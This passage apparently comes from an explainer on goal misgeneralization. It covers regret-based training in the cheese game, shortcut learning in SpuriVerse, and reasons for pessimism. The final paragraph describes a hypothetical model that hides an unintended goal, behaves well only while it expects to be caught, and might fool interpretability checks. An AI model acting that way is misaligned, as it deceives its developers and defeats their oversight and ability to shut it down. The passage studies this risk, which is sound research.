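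Capable models could also help find the missing cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a training method in which a program keeps choosing levels with high regret, meaning the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent got. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so it sees more and more of those levels. In the cheese game, every version of this method worked when 1% of the original levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed about 10%. When the program could also edit levels to move the cheese, training succeeded in some tests even with no separating levels at the start. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect stronger AI systems to be better at finding such levels.

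Learning to avoid one shortcut may also help models avoid others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 multimodal models on 124 misleading patterns in real pictures and found that even the best often relied on them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples improved results on patterns not included in the fine-tuning, but somewhat reduced overall performance.

### Grounds for pessimism

On the pessimistic reading, a model's abilities can improve without its goals improving. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by using one learned part to predict what its actions will do and another to score the outcomes. If the scoring is wrong, better predictions make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome. A capable agent can take many steps towards the wrong goal, as the sphere-visiting agent did, whereas a classifier that follows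 a shortcut gives one wrong label at a time.

The regret method also has limits that may matter more outside games. It needs a correct reward on the rare levels and a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the most complex of the three games, one version had to estimate this from the agent's own past attempts and did worse than ordinary training.

Some cues may occur together in every training set, however large. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's meetings before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice always met friends in restaurants. Booking a restaurant and booking what Alice preferred would have earned the same approval every time, so more records from those years would not have helped the assistant tell the two goals apart. It might keep booking restaurants during the pandemic even if it knew that Alice now preferred video calls.

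The case that most worries Shah and colleagues is a model that has a goal its developers did not intend and knows they will shut it down if it misbehaves. Such a model would behave well in training for as long as it expected to be caught. Counterexamples in the training data would not expose it, because it would answer each one correctly. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest also examining a model's internal computation, though a model might learn to deceive those checks too. The vision results offer little guidance here, because an image classifier does not hide its shortcuts. One that relies on snow to recognise polar bears will make mistakes as soon as someone shows it a bear on grass.
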